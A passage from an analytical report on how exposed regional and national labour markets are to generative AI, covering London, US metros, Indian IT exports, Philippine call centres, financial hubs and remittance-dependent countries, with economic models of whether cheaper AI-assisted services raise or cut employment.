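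About 313,000 Londoners, or 6% of workers, are in jobs at Level 4, the highest of the ILO index's four bands, where AI could automate most tasks. Almost 90% of them do administrative or clerical work. Another 748,000, or 14%, are at Level 3, which includes accountants, economists and software developers. AI could automate many of their tasks, but some important ones are still difficult to automate. The other exposed workers, a quarter of London's workforce, are at Levels 1 and 2, which include management consultants and marketing professionals.

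Many of London's jobs are exposed because the city has so many bankers and consultants, but its clerks have the most exposed jobs, those at Level 4. Level 4 jobs are mostly in the bottom third of London's pay distribution, while many people in the 70th to 90th percentiles work in professional jobs at Levels 2 and 3. Just over half of graduates are in exposed occupations, but only 5% are at Level 4, compared with 9% of people whose highest qualification is A-levels, the exams that English pupils take at 18.

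Finance has an unusually large share of its workers near the top of the scale, with 35% at Level 3 and 11% at Level 4. Health and education have low exposure overall because much of their work happens in person, but they are such large employers that their back offices have almost 43,000 Level 4 workers, about 14% of London's total.

Men and women in London have similar exposure overall, but 8% of women are at the ILO's Level 4, compared with 4% of men. Women hold almost 60% of Level 4 jobs and 45% of all jobs. The OECD finds that women are more exposed than men in most regions, but not in Greater London, Zurich or the area around Oslo. Unlike the ILO levels, the OECD measure does not separate clerical from professional work, so it probably gives more weight to the men in London's banks and software firms.

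Younger Londoners are more exposed than older ones. 52% of those aged 16 to 29 work in exposed occupations, compared with 47% of those aged 30 to 49 and 39% of those over 50. Young people are more likely to have gone to university and then taken office jobs, and many start in administrative posts that lead to professional ones. Dwan-O'Reilly adds that junior staff usually do the more routine tasks within an occupation. An index that gives a trainee accountant and a partner the same score therefore probably understates the trainee's exposure.

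Most of London's exposed jobs are in the boroughs in and around the central business district, although the share of jobs exposed varies little across the rest of the capital. Exposure is more sharply divided in Beijing. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds the highest exposure in a triangle of knowledge-service districts that includes Zhongguancun, the city's science and technology hub. Exposure spread outwards between 2018 and 2024 but did not reach the outer suburban counties.

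Job adverts give an early sign of how London's employers are responding to AI. By the end of March 2026, 7% of adverts in the capital asked for AI skills, compared with about 2% in other UK regions. London's share had more than tripled since the start of 2024. Adverts for the most exposed occupations have fallen furthest since 2019. In the first quarter of 2026, adverts rose from a year earlier at most exposure levels, but Level 4 recovered least. Dwan-O'Reilly doesn't confidently attribute this to AI, because hiring was cooling after the pandemic anyway, particularly in technology and professional services.

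### How the map reversed

A similar map from 2019 gives nearly the opposite ranking. *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton 2019), the earlier of the two Brookings studies that Orrell compares, estimated the share of current work tasks that machines and software could take over. The most exposed places were small industrial metros such as Kokomo, Indiana, and Hickory, North Carolina, where the share reached 55%. Among large metros, Toledo had the highest share, at 50%. San Jose (40%) and Washington (39%) were among the least exposed, along with New York, Boston and Durham.

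In Brookings's 2019 study, university towns such as Ithaca, New York, and Charlottesville, Virginia, looked "relatively well-insulated", as did the state capitals Bismarck, North Dakota, and Santa Fe, New Mexico. Digital Planet now lists Ithaca among the 25 metros with the highest risk of losing jobs to AI. Between Brookings's 2019 and 2025 studies, San Jose went from one of the least exposed large metros to the most exposed, while Toledo became less exposed. The percentages on the two studies' maps are not comparable, because the 2019 study covered every kind of automation, including robots, and the 2025 study covered only language models.

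The OECD finds the same reversal in other countries. It estimated how many jobs were at high risk from the technology available at the end of 2021, before ChatGPT. The share was under 1% in Greater London and almost 29% in La Guajira, Colombia, the highest of any region. In 22 of the 28 countries with data for several regions, the capital region had the country's lowest share. But Greater London has the highest exposure to generative AI in the OECD, and La Guajira has the lowest in Colombia. A few regions, including Sicily and Andalusia, score low on both measures.

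Part of the reversal predates ChatGPT. In November 2019, ten months after its automation study, Brookings published a separate report on AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *15 cities where AI is about to kill jobs* (2019) quotes the report's finding that small rural communities were "significantly less exposed" than large, dense cities. Some of the difference between the two Brookings maps that Orrell compares therefore comes from measuring exposure to AI instead of automation in general, not from a change in the technology. However, the November list also ranked manufacturing hubs highly, and they have mostly dropped out of the newer maps based on language models.

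The January 2019 map may still be a reasonable guide to robots. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) maps both robotics and generative AI exposure for American counties, and finds that the two scores move in opposite directions as an occupation's pay and educational requirements rise. Kokomo's low exposure to language models won't protect it if cheap, capable robots arrive. Similarly, Dwan-O'Reilly finds that generative AI can do little of the work of London's transport workers, but expects automated driving to threaten some of their jobs in the medium term.

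### Tourist islands, university towns and state capitals

Software, finance and consulting explain the high exposure of San Jose and London well, but Spain's most exposed provinces also include holiday destinations. Mestre Gascon, Naya Pons and colleagues (2025) put Madrid first, at over 21.5%, but Málaga, Alicante and the two Canary Island provinces, Las Palmas and Santa Cruz de Tenerife, are also consistently above 20%. The lowest scores, between about 17.5% and 18.5%, are in inland provinces such as Soria, Zamora and Teruel, which depend more on farming and traditional manufacturing.

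The tourist provinces score highly because many people there work in shops, administrative services, schools and hospitals. Mestre Gascon and colleagues treat much of this work as exposed to AI, including customer service, stock management and record-keeping. Women have higher exposure than men in every province, usually by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, partly because more of them work in these industries.

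The method may exaggerate this result. Spanish provincial statistics count jobs by industry, so the researchers gave each industry a factor between 0.06 and 0.30, based mainly on Tomlinson and colleagues' Copilot scores and partly on their own judgement. Everyone in retail gets the same factor, so if head offices are mostly in Madrid and the Canaries have mostly shops, it overstates exposure in the Canaries and understates it in Madrid. The narrow range of factors also limits how much the provinces' exposure scores can differ. The Spanish study is good evidence that large, ordinary service industries matter, but weak evidence that a beach resort is nearly as exposed as a financial centre.

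Estimates of exposure in university towns depend even more on how researchers score particular jobs. The OECD finds education about four percentage points more exposed than the average industry, and Mestre Gascon and colleagues also count it among the industries that raise a province's score. But on the ILO index, education is one of London's least exposed sectors, and primary school teachers have only limited exposure. Universities employ more researchers and administrators than primary schools, which should raise their exposure on any of these measures, but it is uncertain by how much.

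Evidence from the Philadelphia area supports the view that universities and governments raise exposure. Scavette and colleagues found the largest shares of exposed jobs in Trenton-Princeton and State College, two of the area's smaller metros. Trenton-Princeton has New Jersey's state government and Princeton University, and State College has Pennsylvania State University. The lowest shares were in Vineland, New Jersey, and in Gettysburg, which is also near the bottom of Indeed's ranking. Scavette and colleagues used job counts and Indeed used job adverts, so their agreement about Gettysburg gives some reassurance about both methods.

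The three largest exposed occupations in the Philadelphia metro area are general office clerks, customer service representatives (47,010 jobs) and secretaries (34,970), with about 133,500 jobs in total. The area also has many lawyers, scientists and financial analysts, but its largest exposed occupation that usually requires a degree is accountants and auditors, with less than a quarter as many jobs as those three combined. Customer service representatives there earn a median of $45,280 a year, compared with $84,080 for accountants.

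Knowledge work drives regional exposure if the term includes clerks, receptionists and call-centre staff. Counting only graduates in prestigious professions gives a much poorer guide to exposure. These groups are paid very differently, so the distinction affects how much income a region stands to lose.

### A high share or a high number

The places with the largest share of jobs exposed often don't have the largest number of exposed jobs. The two measures are easy to confuse. City AM wrote that London had "the highest number of jobs exposed to generative AI", but the OECD's 77% figure is a share of jobs, and the OECD did not rank regions by number.

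London has 2.4 million workers in exposed occupations, mostly because it is so large. If 38% of its workers were in such occupations, as in the UK as a whole, it would still have almost 2 million. Its unusual concentration of office work accounts for the other 400,000 or so, about one in six.

University towns often have fewer exposed workers than large cities, but GlobeSt's *University cities emerge as hidden hotspots for AI driven displacement* (2026), reporting on Digital Planet's index, notes that even a modest number of lost jobs there would be a large share of the local economy. Suppose half of a university town's 60,000 workers are in exposed occupations. Those 30,000 people would hardly show up in national statistics, and London has about 80 times as many exposed workers. But if one in five of them lost their jobs, 6,000 people, many with similar skills, would be looking for work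 in a town with few other large employers.

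## Countries that earn their living from knowledge services

When a city such as London loses office work, the rest of the country can share the cost through national taxes and benefits. Luxembourg and Singapore are not part of a larger country that could do this. India and the Philippines have large economies beyond office services, but they rely on those services for export income. AI could harm any of these countries, though the effects would come in a different order and through different channels.

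### Exposure by country

Murugan and colleagues built an AI exposure index for 141 countries by combining ILO job counts, mostly for 2024 or 2025, with Gmyrek and colleagues' exposure scores. Luxembourg has the highest score, 0.37, and Burundi the lowest, 0.14. Singapore is almost level with Luxembourg, and Ireland (0.331) is slightly ahead of the UK (0.329) and the United States (0.323). China, Canada and Saudi Arabia are missing because the ILO doesn't have detailed enough job data for them.

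Luxembourg's score comes largely from its finance industry. Business and administration staff account for 39% of the country's exposure, and legal, social and cultural professionals for another 10%. In Singapore, where 74% of workers are white-collar, managers and business and administration staff account for 45% of exposure. Only 3% of Burundi's workers are white-collar. Subsistence farmers, fishers and hunters account for 69% of its exposure because most people do this work, even though the work itself has a very low score.

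The share of white-collar workers explains 91% of the variation in exposure between countries, or 96% if sales staff are included, compared with 77% for national income. Because the index mostly reflects this share, the ranking is robust, and using Eloundou and colleagues' scores instead hardly changes it. For the same reason, the index adds little to a simple list of white-collar shares. The job data have only 40 broad groups, one of which contains both lawyers and musicians, so the index can't distinguish a country that specialises in law from one that specialises in music.

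Murugan and colleagues also tested their exposure scores against actual AI use. Countries that scored 0.10 higher had about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person in February 2026. On Microsoft's measure, the share of working-age people using generative AI was about 20 percentage points higher. Exposure alone explained 77% of the variation in Claude use, 61% of the variation in Microsoft's measure and 81% of the variation in countries' ranking by ChatGPT use.

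However, exposure scores added almost nothing to these predictions of AI use once Murugan and colleagues accounted for national income and the share of white-collar workers. Rich countries with many office workers use more AI. The researchers didn't test for effects on employment or pay because they considered the international data too thin to detect them.

### Why India's score is misleading

India scores 0.217, a third below the United States and slightly below Tajikistan. White-collar jobs make up 14% of its employment and farming 35%. By this average, AI should matter much less to India than to Ireland.

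But India also has one of the world's largest industries selling software and office services to foreign companies. Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* puts the tech sector's workforce at 5.95 million, which is roughly 1% of all Indian workers. If their average exposure is 0.6, removing them from the calculation would lower India's national average only from 0.217 to 0.213.

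The industry matters far more to India's foreign earnings. Business Standard reports estimated tech exports of $246 billion for the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, up 5.6% from $233 billion. IANS's *Indian IT sector’s revenue growth to remain stable at 6 pc* (2026) gives $418 billion, but this exceeds the industry's entire revenue of $315 billion, so it is probably the total for all of India's services exports. If so, tech accounts for about three-fifths of them.

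Much of India's knowledge-services work is in a few cities, including Bengaluru and Hyderabad. These cities have knowledge-based economies, although India as a whole does not. Their prospects depend heavily on AI adoption abroad, since IANS attributes 53% of IT spending to the United States and 33% to Europe. A Bengaluru engineer who maintains software for a New York bank could lose her work because the bank adopts AI, even if no Indian company does.

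The Philippines has a similarly modest average AI exposure score of 0.252. Filipino women score 0.296 and men 0.221, because more women work in clerical, sales and professional jobs. In India, where many women work in farming, women score lower than men.

### Indian IT: lower prices before fewer jobs

Indian IT firms traditionally charged foreign clients by the hour, at lower rates than the clients would have paid at home. AI reduces the hours needed, and clients want the savings. The head of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian provider, said its clients were demanding the same work for 25% to 30% less (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026, *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*).

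AI accounts for only part of this pressure. According to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026), the bank Nomura finds that AI-related savings for clients have reached 25% to 40%, but clients typically got 15% to 25% off when they renewed contracts even before AI. Nomura expects AI price cuts to reduce Indian IT revenue by 3% to 4% in the year to March 2027. It thinks the effect could begin to fade within two or three quarters, since much of the business has already gone through one round of cuts.

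Many new contracts pay for results instead of hours. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT firm, now does this in about 80% of its contracts for finance, human resources and other business services. In a more extreme case that Ishwarbharath B and colleagues describe, HCLTech agreed to manage cloud systems for the German utility E.ON without payment for the first year. Later payments depend on efficiency gains and other results. Under such contracts, an exporter can profit if AI works better than expected, but can lose money if the exporter promised too much. The head of Tech Mahindra says some rivals are assuming productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years.

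Employment has held up better than prices. The tech sector added 135,000 jobs in the year to March 2026, a rise of 2.3%. In the following six months, the five largest IT services firms added 16,055 people, compared with 3,097 a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The earlier figure was unusually low because of layoffs at TCS, so the increase doesn't indicate a boom.

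Analysts disagree about whether revenue can now grow without more staff. Nasscom, the industry's trade association, says this is already happening, and the 2025–26 figures support it, since exports grew more than twice as fast as the workforce. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, argues that the relationship is "largely still linear". He expects the top five firms to increase their staff by 3% to 4% this year, in line with industry revenue growth of 2% to 4%. His forecast covers only the largest firms, which have been growing slowly, so he and Nasscom could both be right.

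It is also unclear which workers are losing out. A former finance chief of Infosys told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that coding agents had ended the need for large numbers of entry-level engineers. Nasscom's president says university recruitment has fallen significantly. Yet new graduates made up 60% to 65% of the net increase in staff at the top five firms, and TCS expects to hire 25,000 of them this year.

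Mid-career engineers may be at greater risk. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs exceed replacement hiring, particularly for people with five to 12 years of experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. Hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16% a year, but many of those being laid off lack the skills for these jobs. Graduates usually cost less than the people they replace, so a firm could employ more people while spending less on wages.

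Shops and landlords in Bengaluru and Hyderabad depend on engineers' pay. Company staff totals cover every location, so they don't show whether either city has gained or lost jobs. Work that leaves an Indian supplier may also stay in the same city, because foreign companies run more than 1,700 of their own offices in India, known as global capability centres. If a British bank moves work from Infosys to its own staff in Bengaluru, Infosys loses a contract but the city keeps the jobs.

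### Philippine call centres: more work, but perhaps fewer workers

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion. Most of them work in contact centres and related office services. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) puts this segment at 1.68 million full-time staff. The segment added about 60,000 workers, or roughly 4%. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan points out that this growth doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because firms might have hired even more people without it.

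In the Philippine knowledge-services industry, revenue is growing faster than employment. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports forecasts that revenue will grow by 5.3% in 2026 and jobs by 3.6%. But revenue also grew a percentage point faster than jobs in 2023, when few call centres had had time to reorganise around generative AI, so some of the gap may come from higher prices or a shift to more valuable services rather than from AI.

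The industry's association, IBPAP, originally aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028. It has replaced this target with two scenarios, which Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) sets out. Dividing revenue by jobs gives the last column:

| | Revenue | Jobs | Revenue per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | $21,300 |
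| 2028, slower growth | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |
| 2028, faster growth | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |

Revenue per job rises by 10% or 11% in both scenarios, so the difference between gaining 250,000 jobs and losing 40,000 comes almost entirely from how much work Philippine firms win. Industry revenue must grow by about 10% over three years to keep everyone employed, but in the slower scenario it grows by only 7%.

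The lower target is weak evidence of harm from AI. Punongbayan calculates that reaching 2.5 million jobs would have required growth of 9.6% a year, while employment grew by 3.7% in 2025, so that target was probably too ambitious anyway. American politicians and regulators have also proposed measures to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad, which might lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines even if AI made no difference.

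Official totals may miss some people who have lost work. Philippine employers can put staff on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American outsourcing company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers after the telecoms company Verizon ended a contract. The affected sites included Cebu and Iloilo, far from Manila. The complaint does not cite AI as a cause, but the case illustrates how quickly one foreign client's decision can affect jobs in a provincial city.

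AI has reduced India's export prices before reducing its total employment. In the Philippines, employment may fall first, because automated customer service can handle a routine call without a worker. Export revenue could keep rising while employment falls, as in IBPAP's slower scenario.

### Whether cheaper services will bring in more work

Exporters could avoid these losses if lower prices attract enough new business. A firm that cuts its prices by 30% must sell 43% more work to earn the same revenue (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). If AI also lets each employee do 43% more, the firm needs the same number of staff to do that work.

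There are good reasons to expect some extra demand. Nasscom argues that cheaper development will make custom software affordable for small and medium-sized businesses, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). Large companies might also replace old systems that were previously too expensive to modernise. Nasscom expects software maintenance, routine infrastructure work and call centres to shrink, and cybersecurity, AI infrastructure and AI governance to grow.

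Some Indian firms are already growing quickly. In the quarter to June 2026, revenue rose by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, both mid-sized providers. The much larger TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by only 1% to 3%. The smaller firms have won some of their new business from the larger ones, so their growth doesn't prove that clients are buying more overall. The head of TCS says new work has so far made up for the price cuts.

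Exporters can also sell AI-assisted work directly. TCS plans to turn 1% to 1.5% of its workforce into engineers who help clients adopt AI, according to *TCS bets on 8,900 AI deployment engineers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nomura estimates that AI-related work makes up about 10% of the Indian industry's business and could reach 15% to 20% by March 2028. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) estimates AI revenue at $10–12 billion, or 3% to 4% of the total. Nomura and Nasscom presumably define AI work differently, and a firm under pressure from investors has an incentive to define it broadly.

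Punongbayan sees opportunities for the Philippines in complex customer support, financial analysis, healthcare administration and supervision of automated systems. Omega Healthcare, for example, has discussed increasing its Philippine staff from 2,500 to 5,000 by the end of 2026. These jobs require more specialised knowledge than answering routine calls, so they may not go to the people who lose call-centre work.

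The most serious problem for both countries is that AI reduces the value of cheap labour. Suppose an American bank employs 100 engineers through an Indian supplier and saves $50,000 a year on each, or $5 million in total. If AI cuts the team to ten, the bank saves only $500,000 and may prefer to have those ten in its own building. Nasscom agrees that AI is narrowing India's labour-cost advantage and that some clients are taking work in-house. More demand for software worldwide would then help India less than it would have in the past.

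### Countries that host banks and multinationals

Luxembourg, Singapore and Ireland also sell knowledge services abroad, but much of their income comes from hosting foreign firms or investment funds. These firms can use AI to cut staff without lowering their prices. The host country could then lose jobs while its export income and tax revenue stay the same or rise.

Luxembourg would probably lose jobs to AI before it lost the profits of its fund industry. An investment fund usually charges a percentage of the money it manages, however many people prepare its accounts. If AI does half of the accounting, the fund's managers can keep the savings as profit, which Luxembourg can tax. Nearly half of the people who work in Luxembourg live in France, Belgium or Germany, so towns across the border would bear some of the job losses. Luxembourg would also collect less tax on wages, and a firm with few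 local staff might find it easier to move elsewhere. Public finances would suffer more if the funds themselves left.

Singapore's exposure is more concentrated in management and administration. Many multinationals run their Asian operations from there, and AI could let them do so with smaller offices. This would reduce hiring before it reduced the companies' profits or tax payments. Many of Singapore's professionals are foreigners on work passes, and some who lost their jobs would leave. Unemployment might rise only slightly as a result, but local businesses would still lose customers.

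In Ireland, 38% of city jobs and 25% of rural jobs are exposed to generative AI, according to OECD figures cited in Maguire's *How will generative AI impact jobs across Ireland?* (2024). Maguire expects Dublin and Cork to be affected most because of their technology, pharmaceutical and financial industries. The city figure is probably comparable with the OECD's urban average of 32%.

In Ireland, AI may raise or lower tax revenue before it affects employment. The Irish government gets a large share of its corporation tax from a few multinationals, whose profits depend on sales around the world. If AI makes an American software company more profitable, Ireland could collect more tax even as the company cuts staff in Dublin. If a competitor's AI product takes the company's customers, the tax could disappear before anyone in Dublin loses a job, so the government would get little warning from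 employment figures.

### Money that migrants send home

A country with few office workers can still depend on income from a country more exposed to AI. Murugan and colleagues study this through remittances, the money that migrants send to their families. Tajikistan received $6.8 billion in remittances in 2024, or 48% of its GDP. About 79% of its remittances came from Russia in 2021. If that share still held in 2024, Russian remittances were worth more than a third of Tajikistan's GDP.

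Tajikistan's own AI exposure score is 0.222, while Russia's is 0.298. When Murugan and colleagues account for remittances, Tajikistan's score rises to 0.300, about the same as Russia's. This seems high, because Tajikistan also earns a great deal at home. A weighted average with 48% on Russia's score and 52% on Tajikistan's own would be about 0.26, still a substantial increase.

Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador have a similar link with the United States. Remittances equal about 25% of GDP in these countries, and more than 80% come from the US. Their own exposure scores are between 0.23 and 0.25, compared with 0.323 for the United States. Including remittances raises the exposure of 18 of the 19 countries where this income exceeds 10% of GDP.

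The calculation assumes that migrants' earnings are as exposed as the average job in the country where they work. Many migrants work in construction, cleaning, farming or care, where language models can do little of the work. A Honduran roofer in Houston is less exposed than the average American, so her family's income is probably safer than the adjusted score implies. AI could still affect her indirectly if office workers in Houston lost their jobs and stopped paying for new roofs. The risk to Honduras would then depend on how much job losses among American office workers reduced demand for migrants' work.

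## Whether exposure means fewer jobs

As AI cuts the hours Indian IT firms need for each project and the prices they charge, they will need fewer engineers unless clients buy enough extra work. The same is true for lawyers in London and analysts in New York, and an exposure score doesn't show whether their clients will buy that much more.

### How automation removes and adds jobs

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which automation moves from people to machines. Suppose a law firm's software takes over the first reading of contracts. The firm then needs fewer hours of lawyers' time per contract, so it needs fewer lawyers to handle the same number of contracts. But each review also costs less. If the firm lowers its fee, companies may send it contracts they used to sign unread, and these still need a lawyer to negotiate and make the final decision. Clients who send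 no extra contracts save money, which they can spend on something else. The software may also create new tasks, such as checking its output for errors. Total employment falls only if automation removes more jobs than the extra contracts, other spending and new tasks add.

Many of the jobs that replace lost ones could be far from the law firm. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes the economist Alex Imas's argument that, as AI makes cognitive work cheap, people will spend more on things they value partly because a person provides them. The essay cites farming as a precedent. It employed 40% of American workers in 1900 and under 2% today. Americans found other work, but much of it was in cities.

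New kinds of work develop slowly. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970, which averages less than half a percentage point of employment a year. If AI removed 6% of a city's jobs within five years, new occupations would probably replace only some of them in that time, and the rest would have to come from growth in existing occupations.

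A report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, summarised in MacKenzie's *New Report*, argues that economists underestimate job losses because AI might also do the new jobs. A model that writes code may also be able to test it, whereas a power loom could not repair power looms. Tawil's paper for the Carnegie Endowment lists the strength and speed of job creation among the main disagreements between optimists and pessimists. The World Economic Forum projects 89 million net new jobs worldwide by 2032, with AI adding only 400,000, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy*. Such a small global effect could still conceal heavy losses in some cities and gains in others.

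### How much more customers will buy

The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of work by 30%, and the price also falls by 30%. If the elasticity is e, sales are multiplied by 0.7^(−e). Each sale needs 0.7 times as much labour as before, so

employment = 0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1 − e)

as a multiple of its original level. The last column of this table shows what happens if the price falls by only 18%.

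| Elasticity | Sales, if the price falls 30% | Jobs, if the price falls 30% | Jobs, if the price falls 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% | −23% |
| 1 | +43% | unchanged | −15% |
| 2 | +104% | +43% | +4% |

The formula optimistically assumes that the whole labour saving reaches customers as an equal percentage cut in price. If wages are 60% of a firm's costs and its other costs stay the same, saving 30% of the labour lowers total cost by only 18%, even if the AI is free. The elasticity then has to be about 1.8, not 1, to keep everyone employed. If the firm faces little competition and keeps the saving as profit, as Luxembourg's fund managers might, the price doesn't fall and 30% of the jobs disappear, whatever the elasticity. The formula also holds wages, working hours, quality and customers' incomes constant. Better quality or richer customers could raise demand even at the old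 price.

Demand can become less elastic as a market matures. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) studied two centuries of American data on textiles, steel and cars. Automation initially increased employment in these industries because demand was highly elastic. When cloth was expensive, many people owned few clothes and bought more as the price fell. Once they had most of what they wanted, further productivity gains reduced employment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen finds that employment in these industries grew in more decades than it shrank, despite persistent productivity growth.

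Knowledge regions sell services in markets at different stages of maturity. A company needs only one set of audited accounts a year and one payroll run a month, even if these become much cheaper, so demand for such work is probably inelastic. Demand for software is probably much more elastic, because many small firms would like custom programs that they can't afford. San Jose could therefore keep more of its jobs than a town of payroll and claims processors, even though its exposure score is higher. But Bessen's history suggests that demand for software may not stay elastic indefinitely, because markets can become saturated as they mature.

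### Adopting first and adopting everywhere

A city's firms can sell much more than the market-wide elasticity of demand implies if they cut prices before their competitors do. Suppose Boston and Chicago each have 1,000 analysts doing the same kind of research, and the elasticity of demand for that research is 0.5. Boston's firms adopt AI first, their labour per report and their prices both fall by 30%, and they win many of Chicago's clients. If Boston's sales rise by 65% and Chicago's fall by 40%, Boston needs 1,155 analysts (1,000 × 1.65 × 0.7) and Chicago needs 600.

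Then Chicago's firms adopt the same tools and match Boston's prices. Clients no longer have a reason to prefer Boston, so both cities sell about 20% more than at the start and employ about 837 analysts each. After its hiring boom, Boston has 16% fewer analysts than at the start. If the elasticity of the whole market had been 2, both cities would have ended up with more analysts than they started with.

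People who expect knowledge regions to gain most from AI are often describing the first stage of this example. Their prediction could be right for several years and still be wrong about the long run. Boston could keep part of its lead if clients dislike changing suppliers or if its firms keep finding better ways to use AI, as Orrell expects big cities to do. Access to AI alone is unlikely to preserve that lead, because developers sell their models worldwide.

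### Simple tasks and expert tasks

Two jobs can lose the same share of their tasks and fare very differently. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements, while inventory clerks compiled stock records and calculated prices. After 1980, computers took over much of this routine work in both occupations.

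| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

(Pay is adjusted for inflation.)

The difference comes from the tasks that remained. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks and spent more time solving problems that required specialised knowledge. Fewer people were qualified for the job, so pay rose and employment fell. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that needed the most training and kept counting, stocking and weighing. More people could do this work, so employment rose and pay fell.

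Autor and Thompson tested this idea on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise from the vocabulary of each task's description, treating rare words that belong to a particular field as a sign of specialised work. Occupations that lost simple tasks tended to have rising pay and falling employment relative to other occupations, while those that lost expert tasks tended to have the opposite. Separately, occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them.

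Their explanation depends on workers having to do all the remaining tasks in a job themselves, and on an elasticity above 1. They acknowledge a simpler explanation for the possible decline in accounting clerks, that better software let fewer of them do all the bookkeeping anyone wanted. The distinction matters for a region because training can fix a shortage of qualified people but not a shortage of demand.

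Language models could take either the simple tasks or the expert ones from knowledge workers. If AI takes the formatting, searching and first drafts, a financial centre could end up with fewer but better-paid analysts. Its total pay might hold up, but graduates could struggle to get a first job. If AI takes the difficult analysis, more people could do the work, including people in cheaper places, and Manhattan could lose well-paid jobs to them, much as Goff predicts. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect AI to have both effects, making some elite occupations harder to enter and others easier.

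Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the outcome also depends on the number of tasks in a job and the elasticity of demand. He is more worried about trucking and warehousing than most people are, since a machine that can do one central task may replace a worker whose job contains little else. A management consultant who interviews staff, calms clients and presents to the board is harder to replace. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* adds that automating most of a job can make the worker's remaining part more valuable, because the job can't be finished without it. But if employers come to believe they could soon automate that part too, the effect on pay becomes harder to predict.

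### What the American AI Jobs Risk Index predicts

Digital Planet's American AI Jobs Risk Index, published in March 2026, goes further than exposure scores by predicting how many jobs each place will lose. Digital Planet estimates a national loss of 9.3 million jobs over the next two to five years, or about 6% of the 151 million jobs the index covers, with a range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million. The lost wages would total $757 billion a year, with a range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

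The predicted job losses are 57% for writers and authors and 55% for computer programmers. By industry, they range from 18% in information to under 1% in hotels and restaurants. Half of the losses come from 26 occupations, so a metro's predicted loss depends heavily on how many of its people work in them. San Jose has the highest predicted loss of any metro, at 9.9%, according to The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*. Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle, Austin and Boston are also among the highest. The often-quoted 11.3% for Washington covers only the District of Columbia, not its suburbs in Maryland and Virginia.

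New York's predicted job loss is large mainly because New York has so many jobs. It would lose more than 600,000 of about 9 million, or roughly 7%, only slightly above the national average. San Jose would lose a share of its jobs 1.6 times the average. Even the strongest advocates of the decline argument therefore expect job losses to be spread fairly evenly, with a few hubs well above the rest.

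### From chatbot use to job losses

The exposure scores that Digital Planet also publishes play no part in its job-loss predictions. Digital Planet describes a separate calculation in its method note:

1. It measures how often people use Claude and Copilot to automate each type of work activity, and divides this by how common the activity is in the American economy.
2. The result has no unit, so it assumes that the most affected tasks are already 25% automated and scales all the others to match.
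3. It moves every task forward by the same distance, 5 units, along an S-shaped "logistic" curve, on which automation starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near 100%.
4. For each occupation, it calculates how much of the work disappears and how far the average expertise of the remaining work changes.
5. It converts these two changes into a percentage job loss, using a statistical relationship that Autor and Thompson estimated from past data.
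6. It reduces the loss for physical jobs by a third, by two-thirds or completely, depending on how physical they are.
7. It multiplies each occupation's percentage by the number of local jobs and adds up the results.

In *AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity reviewed 28 widely cited publications on the subject and criticised the common assumption that employers will replace a worker whenever AI can do the task. Digital Planet's method is more careful than counting exposed jobs as lost. It uses evidence on how employment changed when occupations lost tasks in the past, and it distinguishes between conversations in which Claude does a task outright and those in which it helps a person.

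However, chatbot use is a poor measure of how much of a task employers have automated. Digital Planet predicts that 67% of historians' tasks will be automated, the highest share of any occupation. There are few historians, but many students and hobbyists ask chatbots about history, and the calculation may count their questions as historians' work. For a task with no recorded AI use, predicted automation starts at zero and stays there, however far the curve advances.

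According to its method note, Digital Planet rates how physical a job is from 1 to 5, then subtracts 1 and divides by 5. This is meant to give a scale from 0 to 1, but the result stops at 0.8. Unless this is a typing error, the index gives some physical jobs less protection than its designers intended, and so slightly overstates losses in places that depend on them.

### Two chosen numbers

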